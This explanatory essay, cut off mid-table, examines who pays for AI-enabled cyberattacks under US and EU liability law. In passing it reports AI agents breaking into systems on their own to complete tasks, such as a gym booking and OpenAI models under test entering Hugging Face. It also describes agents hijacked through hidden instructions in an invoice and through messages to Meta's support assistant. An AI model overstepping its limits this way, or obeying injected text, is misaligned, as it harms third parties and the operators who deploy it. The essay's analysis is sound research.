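# Who Pays for AI-Enabled Cyberattacks: Dividing Responsibility Between Model Developers, Agent Operators and Breached Firms

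## The parties, the losses and the basic law

An AI-enabled cyberattack is a break-in to a computer system in which an AI model does some or all of the work. The model may search a network for weak points, write code to exploit them, compose an e-mail that tricks an employee into revealing a password, or run the whole operation with little human direction. As in older attacks, criminals copy personal data, move money out of accounts, or encrypt a firm's files and demand payment for the key. AI connects more companies with the damage, because one company trained the model and another may have deployed it. Both are easier to find than the attacker.

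The attacker seldom pays. US law makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and lets the victim sue, but attackers tend to work anonymously and from abroad, and few could cover the loss even if they were brought to court. The other parties therefore usually bear the loss or shift it among themselves.

The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. The *operator* uses an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, so that it can act as well as answer. The operator supplies the tools and credentials and sets the task. A developer can also be an operator. The *breached firm* is the organisation whose systems the intruder entered, and its *downstream victims* are the customers, patients, employees or business partners whom the breach harms because the firm held their data or served them. *Insurers*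 cover some of these companies. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take its policyholder's place and sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation.

In practice, more parties are often involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts a model and the company that customises it, and points to the difficulty of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a business builds an agent on such a model in a rented data centre and the agent harms another company, the model's developer may never have heard of the business.

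The agent itself cannot pay, because current law treats an AI as property, which cannot be a party to a lawsuit (*Operational Agency*, 2026). The law does not treat it as an employee either. A company is generally liable when an employee breaks into another firm's computers in the course of the job, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says the law currently handles the same act by an AI agent very differently (quoted in eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026).

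### Misuse, hijacking and autonomous incidents

AI systems come into attacks in three ways, and the likely defendants differ in each.

In *misuse*, a person uses an AI system to cause wrongful harm. Suppose a thief subscribes to a commercial model, manipulates it into writing code that exploits an out-of-date server at a regional hospital, and copies the patient records. The hospital might seek compensation from the developer, since the thief is the only operator.

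In *hijacking*, an outsider takes over an agent that someone else runs. Suppose an accountancy practice has an agent that reads incoming invoices, and a fraudster gets it to forward clients' tax files by hiding instructions in an invoice. The practice is an honest operator, but its choices about the agent's access made the theft possible. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) describes a similar real case. In April 2026, hackers used ordinary text messages to persuade Meta's AI support assistant to link existing Instagram accounts to the hackers' own e-mail addresses, which gave them control of accounts including the retailer Sephora's. Meta was both the developer and the operator.

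An *autonomous incident* is an intrusion by an AI agent that no person told to attack. Suppose a logistics company asks its agent to collect a supplier's delivery schedule by Friday. The supplier's website blocks the request, so the agent breaks in through a flaw it finds in the site and copies the customer database along with the schedule. Small incidents have already occurred. Axios reports that a man in Australia told his agent to find him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the reservation software and removed another customer to make room. In a far more serious incident in July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

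An autonomous incident is not misuse, because nobody set out to do wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, likewise puts malicious use and malfunctions in separate categories of risk. The distinction matters less to the breached firm, which must still hire investigators, notify customers and find someone who will pay. If anything, its legal position is simpler on one point, since no criminal stands between the company that ran the agent and the damage. A developer that a hospital sues after misuse can blame the thief, but the logistics company has no thief to blame, and a California statute already bars developers and users of AI from escaping liability by blaming the technology.

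### What the losses are and where they land

A single intrusion can produce several kinds of loss, and they do not all start in the same place.

| Loss | What it consists of | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Response costs | Investigators, lawyers, rebuilt systems, letters to the people affected | The breached firm |
| Interruption | Income and working time lost while systems are down | The breached firm, and any business that depends on it |
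| Ransom | Payment for a decryption key, or for a promise not to publish data | The breached firm, if it pays |
| Stolen funds | Money moved out of accounts | The account holder, or its bank where law or contract requires a refund |
| Harm to downstream victims | Identity fraud, exposed secrets, delayed treatment | The victims, until a judgment or settlement moves the cost to someone else |
| Regulatory penalties | Fines, and orders to improve security | The company the regulator pursues, usually the breached firm |

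The developer appears in the last column only if a regulator pursues it, and the operator appears only if it is also the breached firm. If losses are left where they fall, then in practice the breached firm and its customers pay. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern a market failure because many harms from AI fall on third parties, so the companies that could reduce those harms may have too little reason to spend money reducing them.

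Lawsuits are the main way to shift the cost of an attack. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect claims from breached companies, their workers, customers whose data leaked, and shareholders if the share price falls, with regulators acting separately. The possible defendants are the agent's creator, the company that deployed it and the breached firm itself. They can also sue one another, so a breached firm may be both claimant and defendant over the same intrusion. One expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

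### How often anyone can name the companies involved

A claimant must be able to name the developer or operator it wants to sue, and public information often doesn't identify the company. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and used language models to identify the companies involved from the underlying news reports. Their categories follow the EU's AI Act. The *deployer*, which roughly corresponds to the operator, used the system under its own authority. The *provider* put the system on the market under its own name. The *upstream provider* supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product. A model developer may therefore be a provider or an upstream provider.

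The study's main analysis covers 1,901 incidents, which its researchers compared with the risk warnings that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. Those incidents are a poor guide to how often a company can be named, because the researchers kept only incidents in which they had already identified a listed company as deployer or provider. The full collection contains 3,828 incidents of malicious use, and in 1,706 of them, or 45%, the reports name no deployer or provider. Malicious use includes propaganda and deepfake scams as well as hacking, so the share for cyberattacks alone could be higher or lower. Press coverage also favours large, English-speaking companies, which probably makes companies look easier to identify than they are.

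Counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. The increase was small partly because the sample, limited to companies that file with the regulator, excluded several leading model developers, including OpenAI, and already included some upstream suppliers in another role. It is therefore weak evidence that reporters seldom look beyond a product to the model inside it. There is stronger evidence that companies rarely report incidents themselves, since their own filings covered only 33 of the 1,901, under 2%. A breached firm that wants to know which model its attacker used will mostly have to find out from its own investigators, from the police or through a court order.

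### Negligence

Most civil claims over AI-enabled intrusions will probably rest on negligence, the part of the law that compensates people for harm caused by carelessness. The claimant has to prove every element of negligence, and the hospital's claim against the developer whose model wrote the thief's code shows what each one involves.

The hospital must first establish a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. US courts are cautious about this because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Exceptions depend on factors such as whether the parties had a special relationship or whether the defendant's own conduct created the danger.

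The plaintiff must next show *breach*, meaning that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court treats as reasonable in the circumstances. In older industries, a jury can compare the defendant's conduct with settled customs. Norms of reasonable safety practice in AI are still forming, as Axios notes, so both sides would have to argue from what other developers did, what the defendant's own tests had shown and what a further safeguard would have cost.

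*Cause in fact* requires that the loss would not have happened without the breach of duty. An attacker who could have bought equivalent code on a criminal forum would probably have robbed the hospital anyway, so the dispute is about uplift, meaning what the model added to the attacker's ability.

*Proximate cause* limits liability to harm closely enough connected with the careless act. Courts commonly test the connection by asking whether a reasonable company could have foreseen harm of that kind. The developer will argue that the thief's deliberate crime broke the connection. The last element is *damage*, a loss of a type that the law compensates. If every element is proved against several defendants, the court divides liability for the loss among them, usually in percentages.

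Foreseeability is important to both duty and proximate cause, and what counts as foreseeable changes with events. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP in the article eNCA carried that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if anyone sued it over the Hugging Face incident, but that later defendants could not. Proving that a company should have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen," he said.

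The opacity of AI models makes a breach of duty harder to prove, but a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. The comparison fits some autonomous incidents, since an agent plainly should not leave its test environment and enter a stranger's network. It fits misuse less well, because a model that writes code for a thief may be doing what it does for thousands of honest programmers.

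### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, negligence law usually does not compensate financial loss without injury or property damage, even if the claimant proves carelessness and causation. Courts adopted the rule because the financial harm from one careless act can spread almost without limit, and because businesses can allocate such losses by contract beforehand.

Most of the losses from a data breach are purely financial. If the thief only copies records, the rule excludes the hospital's bills for investigators and lawyers, and the hospital has no contract with the developer under which to claim them. If the attack also shuts down equipment and injures a patient, the rule does not bar the patient's claim. Other cases are harder. Courts disagree, for example, on whether deleted or corrupted data counts as damaged property. States also recognise different exceptions, so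 the same facts can support a claim in one state but not in another.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. US courts traditionally reserve the rule for unusually dangerous activities, and the textbook example is blasting with explosives. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that some people would apply it to an AI agent that breaks out and causes damage, while others would keep to negligence, under which a company is not liable for an accident it could not have foreseen. Under strict liability, the breached firm would not have to argue over what counts as reasonable testing. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard the technology as socially useful.

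Product liability is a separate set of rules for defective products. A claimant may argue that one item left the factory with a flaw, that the design itself was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. In design cases, many US courts ask whether the maker could have adopted a safer and affordable alternative, which is close to asking whether it was careless, even though product liability is often called strict. Courts also differ on whether software is a product at all, and the economic loss rule limits breached firms' claims here too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews work by legal scholars who nevertheless see defective design as a main way to hold developers liable for their agents. These scholars also propose unjust enrichment, under which a court can order a company to hand over profits that it made unfairly at others' expense.

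EU law goes further for individuals harmed by defective software. A new product liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for them to claim compensation. Breached companies cannot claim under it and need another legal basis.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a computer-crime statute, also allows civil suits over unauthorised access, but it requires intent. According to law firms cited by Independent Tribune, no court has decided how to find intent when a program, rather than a person, caused the intrusion. The Act is therefore useful against a thief, but it is doubtful that it would work against the operator of an agent that strayed from its instructions.

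### An unsettled field

Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from AI. The main reasons they give are that outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private, and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the difficulty. The report appeared in February 2026, before that summer's autonomous incidents, which are the clearest examples of the problem.

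*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how each company in the AI supply chain may know only its own part of the risk, often because of commercial confidentiality, and how some dangers arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's. An operator may therefore have been unable to foresee what its agent would do, while the developer may not have known which tools the operator had connected. Both would then have a plausible defence if the breached firm tried to recover its loss.

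Commentators disagree about who should bear primary responsibility. Lior would often place it on the leading AI laboratories, as the parties best placed to bear it, with a share for companies that host or deploy models when their choices contribute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which covers regulated businesses that use AI, would keep primary responsibility with the business using the system, with developers and integrators sharing it where they shaped the risk. Neither position is law yet, and ordinary rules still apply. The law firm Hogan Lovells, interpreting the Safety Report for UK litigators, doubts that uncertainty about AI will excuse a company that fails to meet ordinary standards of care.

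## What a breached firm owes, and to whom

After an intrusion, the breached firm is usually the easiest company for victims to identify. Its downstream victims work for it or gave it their data, and the law in most places requires it to tell them about the theft. Every US state has a notification statute. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm normally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify its regulator, and it must tell the people affected without undue delay when the risk to them is high, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes the Hacker*, a note by the law firm Shumaker. People who receive a notification letter also learn which company to sue. Their negligence claim then depends on whether the firm had a duty to protect them against the thief, and for a long time most US courts would have held that it did not.

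### The duty to guard against someone else's crime

By default, US law does not require a private person to protect another from a criminal. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Ave. Apartment Corp*, Judge Wilkey (1970) listed the reasons courts had given for applying that rule to landlords: the criminal's deliberate act, rather than the landlord's carelessness, is the legal cause of the harm, crimes are hard to foresee, nobody can say precisely how much protection is enough, protection costs money, and policing is the government's job. Companies that lose data to hackers now make nearly all of these arguments.

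In 1959, when Sarah Kline leased an apartment in a Washington building of about 585 units, a doorman stood at the main entrance day and night, and staff watched the lobby and the garage door. By mid-1966 the landlord had let most of this lapse, even though criminals were increasingly attacking and robbing tenants in the hallways and Kline had urged it to secure the building. That November an intruder assaulted and robbed her outside her apartment, two months after a similar attack on another tenant.

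The federal appeals court in Washington held the landlord liable and sent the case back only for a calculation of damages. Only the landlord could guard the entrances and patrol the corridors, and it knew about the earlier crimes. Wilkey found the same logic in the older duties of innkeepers to guests, and of employers, schools, hospitals and carriers to the people in their charge. Someone who submits to another's control gives up some ability to protect himself, so the party in control must take reasonable precautions to protect him. The landlord was "no insurer of his tenants' safety, but he certainly is no bystander", and the duty covered only probable and predictable crimes, since almost any crime is possible.

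A firm that stores personal data is in much the same position as that landlord. A patient can choose a strong password for the hospital's website but cannot encrypt the hospital's database or watch its network at night. The analogy is weaker on notice, because Kline's landlord had a list of crimes in its own hallways, while a firm may know only that hackers often break into firms like it. Kline also suffered physical injuries, so the economic loss rule never came up.

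The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965 and that judges often follow, provides a more general basis for the same duty. Under section 302B, an act can be negligent because it exposes someone to a third person's misconduct, even criminal misconduct, if the actor should have realised that the risk was unreasonable. Under section 448, which deals with causation, a third person's crime normally ends the careless party's liability, unless that party should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime and that somebody might take it. The commentary on section 302B gives examples, including an employer's relationship with its employees and property that is especially tempting to thieves. A database of social security numbers is a good example of such property.

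### Dittman v. UPMC

In 2014 employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) sued it after hackers stole the personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former staff. The stolen data included social security numbers, tax forms and bank account details, which UPMC had required as a condition of employment. The employees said that criminals had used the data to file fraudulent tax returns in their names, and that UPMC had not properly encrypted the data, set up adequate firewalls or adequately checked who was logging in.

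Two lower courts rejected the claim, and their reasons remain the fullest judicial case against a duty. The trial judge feared that recognising one would bring hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and a financial burden that could put organisations out of business. He thought there were no generally accepted standards of data security, and that expert witnesses and juries were a poor way to create them. He reasoned that firms already had a reason to protect their data, that better systems would not necessarily stop a breach, and that the firms were themselves victims of the crime. He also noted that Pennsylvania's legislature had considered data breaches and had required only that firms notify people, leaving enforcement to the attorney general. The intermediate appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

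Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, Justice Baer (2018) wrote that the employees were relying on an existing duty, under which anyone whose own conduct creates a risk must take reasonable care that it does not harm others. UPMC had created such a risk by collecting the data and storing it on a system connected to the internet. The court held that the hackers' crime did not release UPMC, because theft was a foreseeable result of weak security. It also found that the notification statute did not settle the question, since a duty to report a breach has no bearing on a duty to prevent one.

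The court then rejected UPMC's argument that the economic loss rule barred every negligence claim for purely financial harm, apart from a few narrow exceptions. Baer applied a test based on the source of the duty. A claimant can recover financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently of any contract between the parties, but must sue under the contract if the duty exists only because of it. The duty to store data carefully was independent, so the claim could go ahead. This test helps business partners less, because a supplier whose complaint rests on the security clause of its contract would still have to sue under that contract.

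At that stage, the court had to accept the employees' allegations as true, and a jury would still have had to decide whether UPMC's security was careless. UPMC settled in 2021 for $2.65 million, about $43 for each of the 62,000 people before lawyers' fees.

### Courts that disagree

According to Ropes & Gray (2019), a law firm, this was the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a group that litigates for business interests, thought it might become an outlier, because intermediate appeals courts in other states had already rejected such a duty. In *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (Illinois, 2010), for example, the school system had disclosed personal details of more than 1,700 former employees in a mailing. The court refused to add a duty to safeguard information when the legislature had required only notice.

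Georgia's supreme court reached the same conclusion in 2019. A state agency had mistakenly emailed a list containing people's social security numbers, and the court found no general duty in Georgia law to keep such information safe. In Illinois, however, another appeals court panel let employees and customers pursue claims against the insurance broker Aon in 2023, largely because the legislature had by then required companies to maintain reasonable security. A statute that sets a security standard can therefore allow negligence claims even where judges are reluctant to create a duty themselves.

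English judges have been less receptive to negligence claims. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against an electronics retailer that hackers had breached, reasoning that data protection legislation already imposed the relevant duties. The customer could continue only with the claim under that legislation.

*Dittman* concerned an employer, but its reasoning rests mainly on the act of collecting data, so the duty should cover customers and patients as readily as staff. The duty is harder to extend to strangers. Criminals often take over a poorly protected server to attack someone else. That victim never gave the server's owner any data or submitted to its control, so the logic of *Kline* does not help. An argument that the owner's conduct created the risk might help, but courts have rarely had to decide the point.

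### How courts judge reasonable security

A duty of care requires a firm to take reasonable precautions, not to prevent every breach. Judges usually decide what is reasonable by looking first at what similar firms do. Wilkey thought that evidence of custom among landlords of comparable buildings could play a significant role, and he criticised the trial judge for cutting off Kline's attempts to present it. But he ultimately judged the landlord by the level of protection it had provided in 1959. A firm that cuts its security team after customers have signed up might likewise be judged by its earlier level of protection.

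Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a firm can follow custom and still be negligent. The principle goes back to a 1928 storm off New Jersey, in which two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost the coal barges they were towing. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the storm warnings that would have led them to shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A hospital that stores passwords in plain text therefore gains little from showing that other hospitals do it too.

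Hand gave a more exact test fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A tug's crew had carelessly let a moored barge break loose in New York harbour, and the barge sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reduced what the barge's owner could recover, because someone aboard could have saved the barge. A breached firm that sues a developer or an operator can likewise recover less if its own carelessness contributed to the loss.

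Under the Hand formula, a firm must take a precaution if the burden of doing so, *B*, is less than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution would reduce the probability but not eliminate it, *B* is compared with the reduction in *P* multiplied by *L*.

Suppose that a breach would cause a loss of $5 million, and that a firm has a 4% chance of one each year without a certain control. The control costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected annual loss by $150,000 (3% of $5 million). Because the control costs less than the loss it prevents on average, leaving it out is negligent. If the only control that achieves the same reduction costs $200,000 a year, a reasonable firm can do without it. The table shows how an increase in attacks changes that answer.

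| Situation | Yearly chance of a breach, without and with the control | Expected saving | Cost of the control | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap control | 4% and 1% | $150,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Expensive control | 4% and 1% | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |
| AI doubles attacks, and the control still stops three in four | 8% and 2% | $300,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| AI doubles attacks, and the control stops only three in eight | 8% and 5% | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |

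A firm would owe the expensive control if the attack rate rose by a little over a third, because the control's $200,000 price is one and a third times the $150,000 it saves at the current rate. As the last row shows, more attacks increase a firm's obligations only to the extent that its defences still work against them, and AI may change the number of attacks and how well defences work at the same time. AI may also make defences cheaper. If an automated tool cut the price of the expensive control to $140,000, the firm would owe it even if attacks had not increased.

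Few juries do this arithmetic, since judges mostly tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done. The inputs are also uncertain. A firm rarely knows its yearly chance of a breach to within a few percentage points, and a jury that has heard the details of one actual breach is likely to overestimate how probable it was.

### What breaches cost and how many involve AI

The $5 million in the example matches the record average cost of a data breach reported in Claims Journal's July coverage, which its article *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) links to. IBM's annual study had put the average at $4.44 million worldwide and $10.22 million in the United States in 2025. These averages are of limited use to a court because a few very large breaches pull them up, and because IBM's figure counts the breached firm's own costs, such as investigation,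 notification and lost business. Downstream victims claim for their own losses, which may be far larger or, if nobody misuses the data, close to nothing.

The figures on AI are even less certain. IBM found in 2025 that attackers had used AI in 16% of the breaches it studied, mostly to write deceptive messages or impersonate people. The insurance broker Aon forecast in 2026 that nearly 20% of cyberattacks would involve generative AI by 2027, Claims Journal reports. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, so the true share may be higher. The share of attacks that use AI can also rise without increasing a firm's risk, if thieves use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The doubling in the table is therefore an assumption, and a claimant who relied on it would need evidence about the firm's own industry.

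### Regulators and safe harbours

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces security standards without proving negligence, mainly under a 1914 statute against unfair business practices. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment card details of more than 619,000 customers and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that the agency had no power over data security and had never told companies what it required.

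A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. The judges saw this as a cost-benefit test that a company could apply to its own security. Much like the Hand formula, the test weighs the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better protection.

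Three years later a different appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without saying what that meant. The agency's later orders have been more specific. Its 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, required the company to destroy data it did not need and bound the chief executive personally, even if he moved to another company. But the FTC has limited power to compensate victims. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, and consumers cannot sue under the statute themselves.

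EU law imposes the duty directly through Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires firms that handle personal data to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the likelihood and severity of harm. Most of these factors would be familiar to an American judge. The reference to the state of the art raises the requirement as technology improves, whatever other firms in the industry do. Regulators can fine a firm that breaks Article 32 up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation separately.

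In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on compensation claims after hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. In the US, the burden of proof is on the claimant. The court also held that a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage, so people can claim before any fraud occurs.

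Several US states have passed laws, known as *safe harbours*, to give firms more certainty about their liability after a breach. Ohio's 2018 law, the first of these, gives a firm a defence to negligence-type claims over a data breach if it maintains a written security programme in line with a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Utah enacted a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year only blocks punitive damages, and Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies against class actions unless they were grossly negligent or worse. A firm must still prove that it followed the framework, Ohio's defence does not cover contract claims, and no state can bind the FTC. Frameworks also change slowly, and Ohio gives firms a year to adapt to a revision, so a firm could keep its defence while its security falls behind attackers'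 methods.

### Whether faster attacks raise the standard

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates, became public in October 2026 under the name PHP2Shell. They could let an outsider run code on a server without a password. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody then knew how to exploit it, and the volunteers and staff responsible could not agree on a fix. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure".

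The flaw became urgent on 11 August, when the security firm Calif, working under an OpenAI programme to audit open-source software, reported a working way to reach it. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. A weakness that had been theoretical two years earlier was now practical, partly because of AI-assisted review. This matters for the Hand formula because firms used to be able to treat the probability of harm from many known but seemingly harmless flaws as near zero.

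The developers planned a coordinated release, but news of the flaws leaked on 20 October and the fixes came out the next day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October and says that mass activity began shortly after the release. A firm breached on 18 October could not have installed the fixes, because they were not out yet. Its downstream victims would have to fault it for something else, such as failing to notice the intruder or keeping records for years without needing them.

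After 21 October, the question is how quickly a reasonable firm should have updated. The payment card industry's security standard gives companies a month to install critical updates. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a researcher got into a deliberately unpatched server, baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin, in about 19 hours and then published the method. Deniz, a web developer, updated more than 300 sites within 24 hours, helped by an inventory that already showed which server ran which version. The post promotes the tool that kept the inventory, and 300 sites under one developer's control are easier to update than a hospital's old systems, but the example still shows that some firms could update within a day. In a lawsuit, a company that waited three weeks would cite the card industry's one-month deadline, and the claimant would cite Judge Hand's tugboat ruling, which held that following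 industry custom does not always amount to reasonable care.

The danger of the delay is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reported on 22 October that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that they knew of no successful attacks either, and that most of the available attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives the later position. For most firms, the danger in that first week turned out to be lower than the headlines suggested.

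A court would judge the firm by what it could have known on the day. Hundreds of sites went offline on 21 October, and Japanese banks were among those that shut down services. Suppose an online shop makes $40,000 a day and a breach would cause a loss of $5 million. Under the formula, the shop has a duty to close for a day only if closing lowers the chance of a breach by more than 0.8 percentage points. Few shops could have defended a precise estimate at the time, so a court would probably accept either choice from a firm that had weighed it seriously. Whether a firm should have installed the update once it was out is much easier to judge, because installing it took most firms a few hours and official warnings had put them on notice, as the earlier robberies had done for Kline's landlord.

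The clearest carelessness was running software that no longer received updates, which had little to do with speed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, about 15%, had unsupported versions. The count measures exposure and does not show that each system was vulnerable. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. A business that ran unsupported software for years was taking a poor risk even before AI helped anyone find flaws, and a higher attack rate makes that harder to excuse.

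PHP is free software and its licence disclaims liability, so a breached firm is unlikely to recover anything for the flaw from PHP's developers, even after the PHP Foundation's admission. The firm that chose to build on PHP bears that risk in relation to its own customers.

### When the breached firm is an AI developer

The other test of speed that October involved Anthropic. The security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered the company's business systems in under twelve hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents got in through flaws in third-party administrative and sales software and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said that customers' conversations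 with Claude, its source code and its model files were safe. It had noticed part of the activity before Cathedral reported it and blocked the access the same day.

Each company had an interest in its version of events. Cathedral sells security, and Anthropic accused it of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. But both agree that Anthropic, despite its unusual expertise in AI and strong reasons to protect itself, let an automated intruder reach its staff's private information. Those staff were in the same legal position as the UPMC employees, because their employer had collected the data. They probably could have claimed little, though, since Anthropic found no evidence that anyone except Cathedral had used the flaws.

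Either side in a later lawsuit can use the incident. A breached firm can argue that if Anthropic could not keep such agents out, an entry alone proves little about carelessness. A claimant can answer that same-day detection, once a respectable result, may come after the damage is done when an intruder needs less than twelve hours. The route into Anthropic is common. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already a huge problem for everyone. If he is right, the whole industry may be lagging in the way Hand described, and a firm could not defend giving suppliers' software broad access by showing that its peers do the same.

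Wilkey distinguishes the standard, which remains reasonable care in all the circumstances, from the measures that meet it, which vary. As intrusions become faster, courts are likely to expect quick updates, automatic monitoring outside office hours and tighter limits on what any one supplier's software can access. Shumaker expects litigants to dispute whether the misuse of AI was foreseeable and whether controls were sufficient. Each public incident makes foreseeability easier to prove.

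### The objection that liability punishes victims

The trial judge in *Dittman* was right that a breached firm is a victim too. It bears most of the first costs of the attack, then faces a lawsuit from people whose trust it lost because of the theft. The burden is heaviest for small firms. Fisher Phillips' *Data Breach Liability for Pennsylvania Employers Expands* (2018), a law firm's note to employers, stresses that the ruling applies to employers of all sizes, including those without a security specialist. If AI lets criminals attack thousands of small businesses as cheaply as one large one, firms once too obscure to bother with will become targets.

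The main reply is that without liability, the loss stays with employees, patients and customers, who are also victims and could have done nothing to stop the theft. The dissenting judge in the intermediate court made the related point that a duty can be worth imposing even if it does not prevent every breach. Wilkey had answered the objection about cost in 1970. He accepted that landlords would pass on the expense of better security through higher rents, but said that unprotected tenants were already suffering theft and assault and paying higher insurance premiums. Liability in negligence also falls only on careless firms, so a firm that had installed every control worth its cost owes nothing in negligence, however bad the breach.

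The Hand formula already gives small firms some relief. Suppose a florist holds the names and addresses of 2,000 customers, and a breach could do them at most $100,000 of harm. The control that cuts the yearly chance of a breach by three percentage points is worth only $3,000 a year, so a court applying the formula would not require the florist to spend $60,000 on it. But the formula does not depend on whether a firm can pay. A clinic with three doctors and records whose theft would cause a $5 million loss owes the same $60,000 control as a large company with the same records, even if the expense would put the clinic out of business. The objection is strong here, and the reply has to be that patients should not bear a risk merely because their clinic is small.

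Clinics and shops can limit the harm from a breach by deleting old records, which is often cheaper than improving their defences. The theft at UPMC, for example, included former employees' data. Small firms can also buy security as a service, and cyber insurers increasingly make basic controls a condition of cover. Some state laws make allowances for small firms. In Ohio, courts consider a firm's size and resources when deciding whether its security programme qualifies for the safe harbour. A 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they meet certain security requirements, which for the smallest are little more than password rules and staff training. A careless firm must still compensate the people whose data it lost.

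## What a model developer owes to the victims of misuse

A firm that loses personal data chose to collect it, but the developer of the model used in the theft has normally never dealt with that firm or its customers and holds nothing of theirs. The law is unsettled on whether selling a service to the attacker is enough to give the developer a duty of care to the victims, and no US court appears to have decided the question for a cyberattack.

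### What developers have seen and stopped

Developers would struggle to call such attacks unforeseeable, because some publish accounts of the attacks they find. In an August threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health providers and emergency services, and had sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. In November the company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly thirty technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers "succeeded in a small number of cases", according to the statement in Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025),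 Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people making only a few decisions in each intrusion.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists several of them alongside the two earlier cases.

| Operation | Reported | Organisations targeted | What the attackers got |
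|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft for ransom | August 2025 | At least 17 | Health, financial and other sensitive records |
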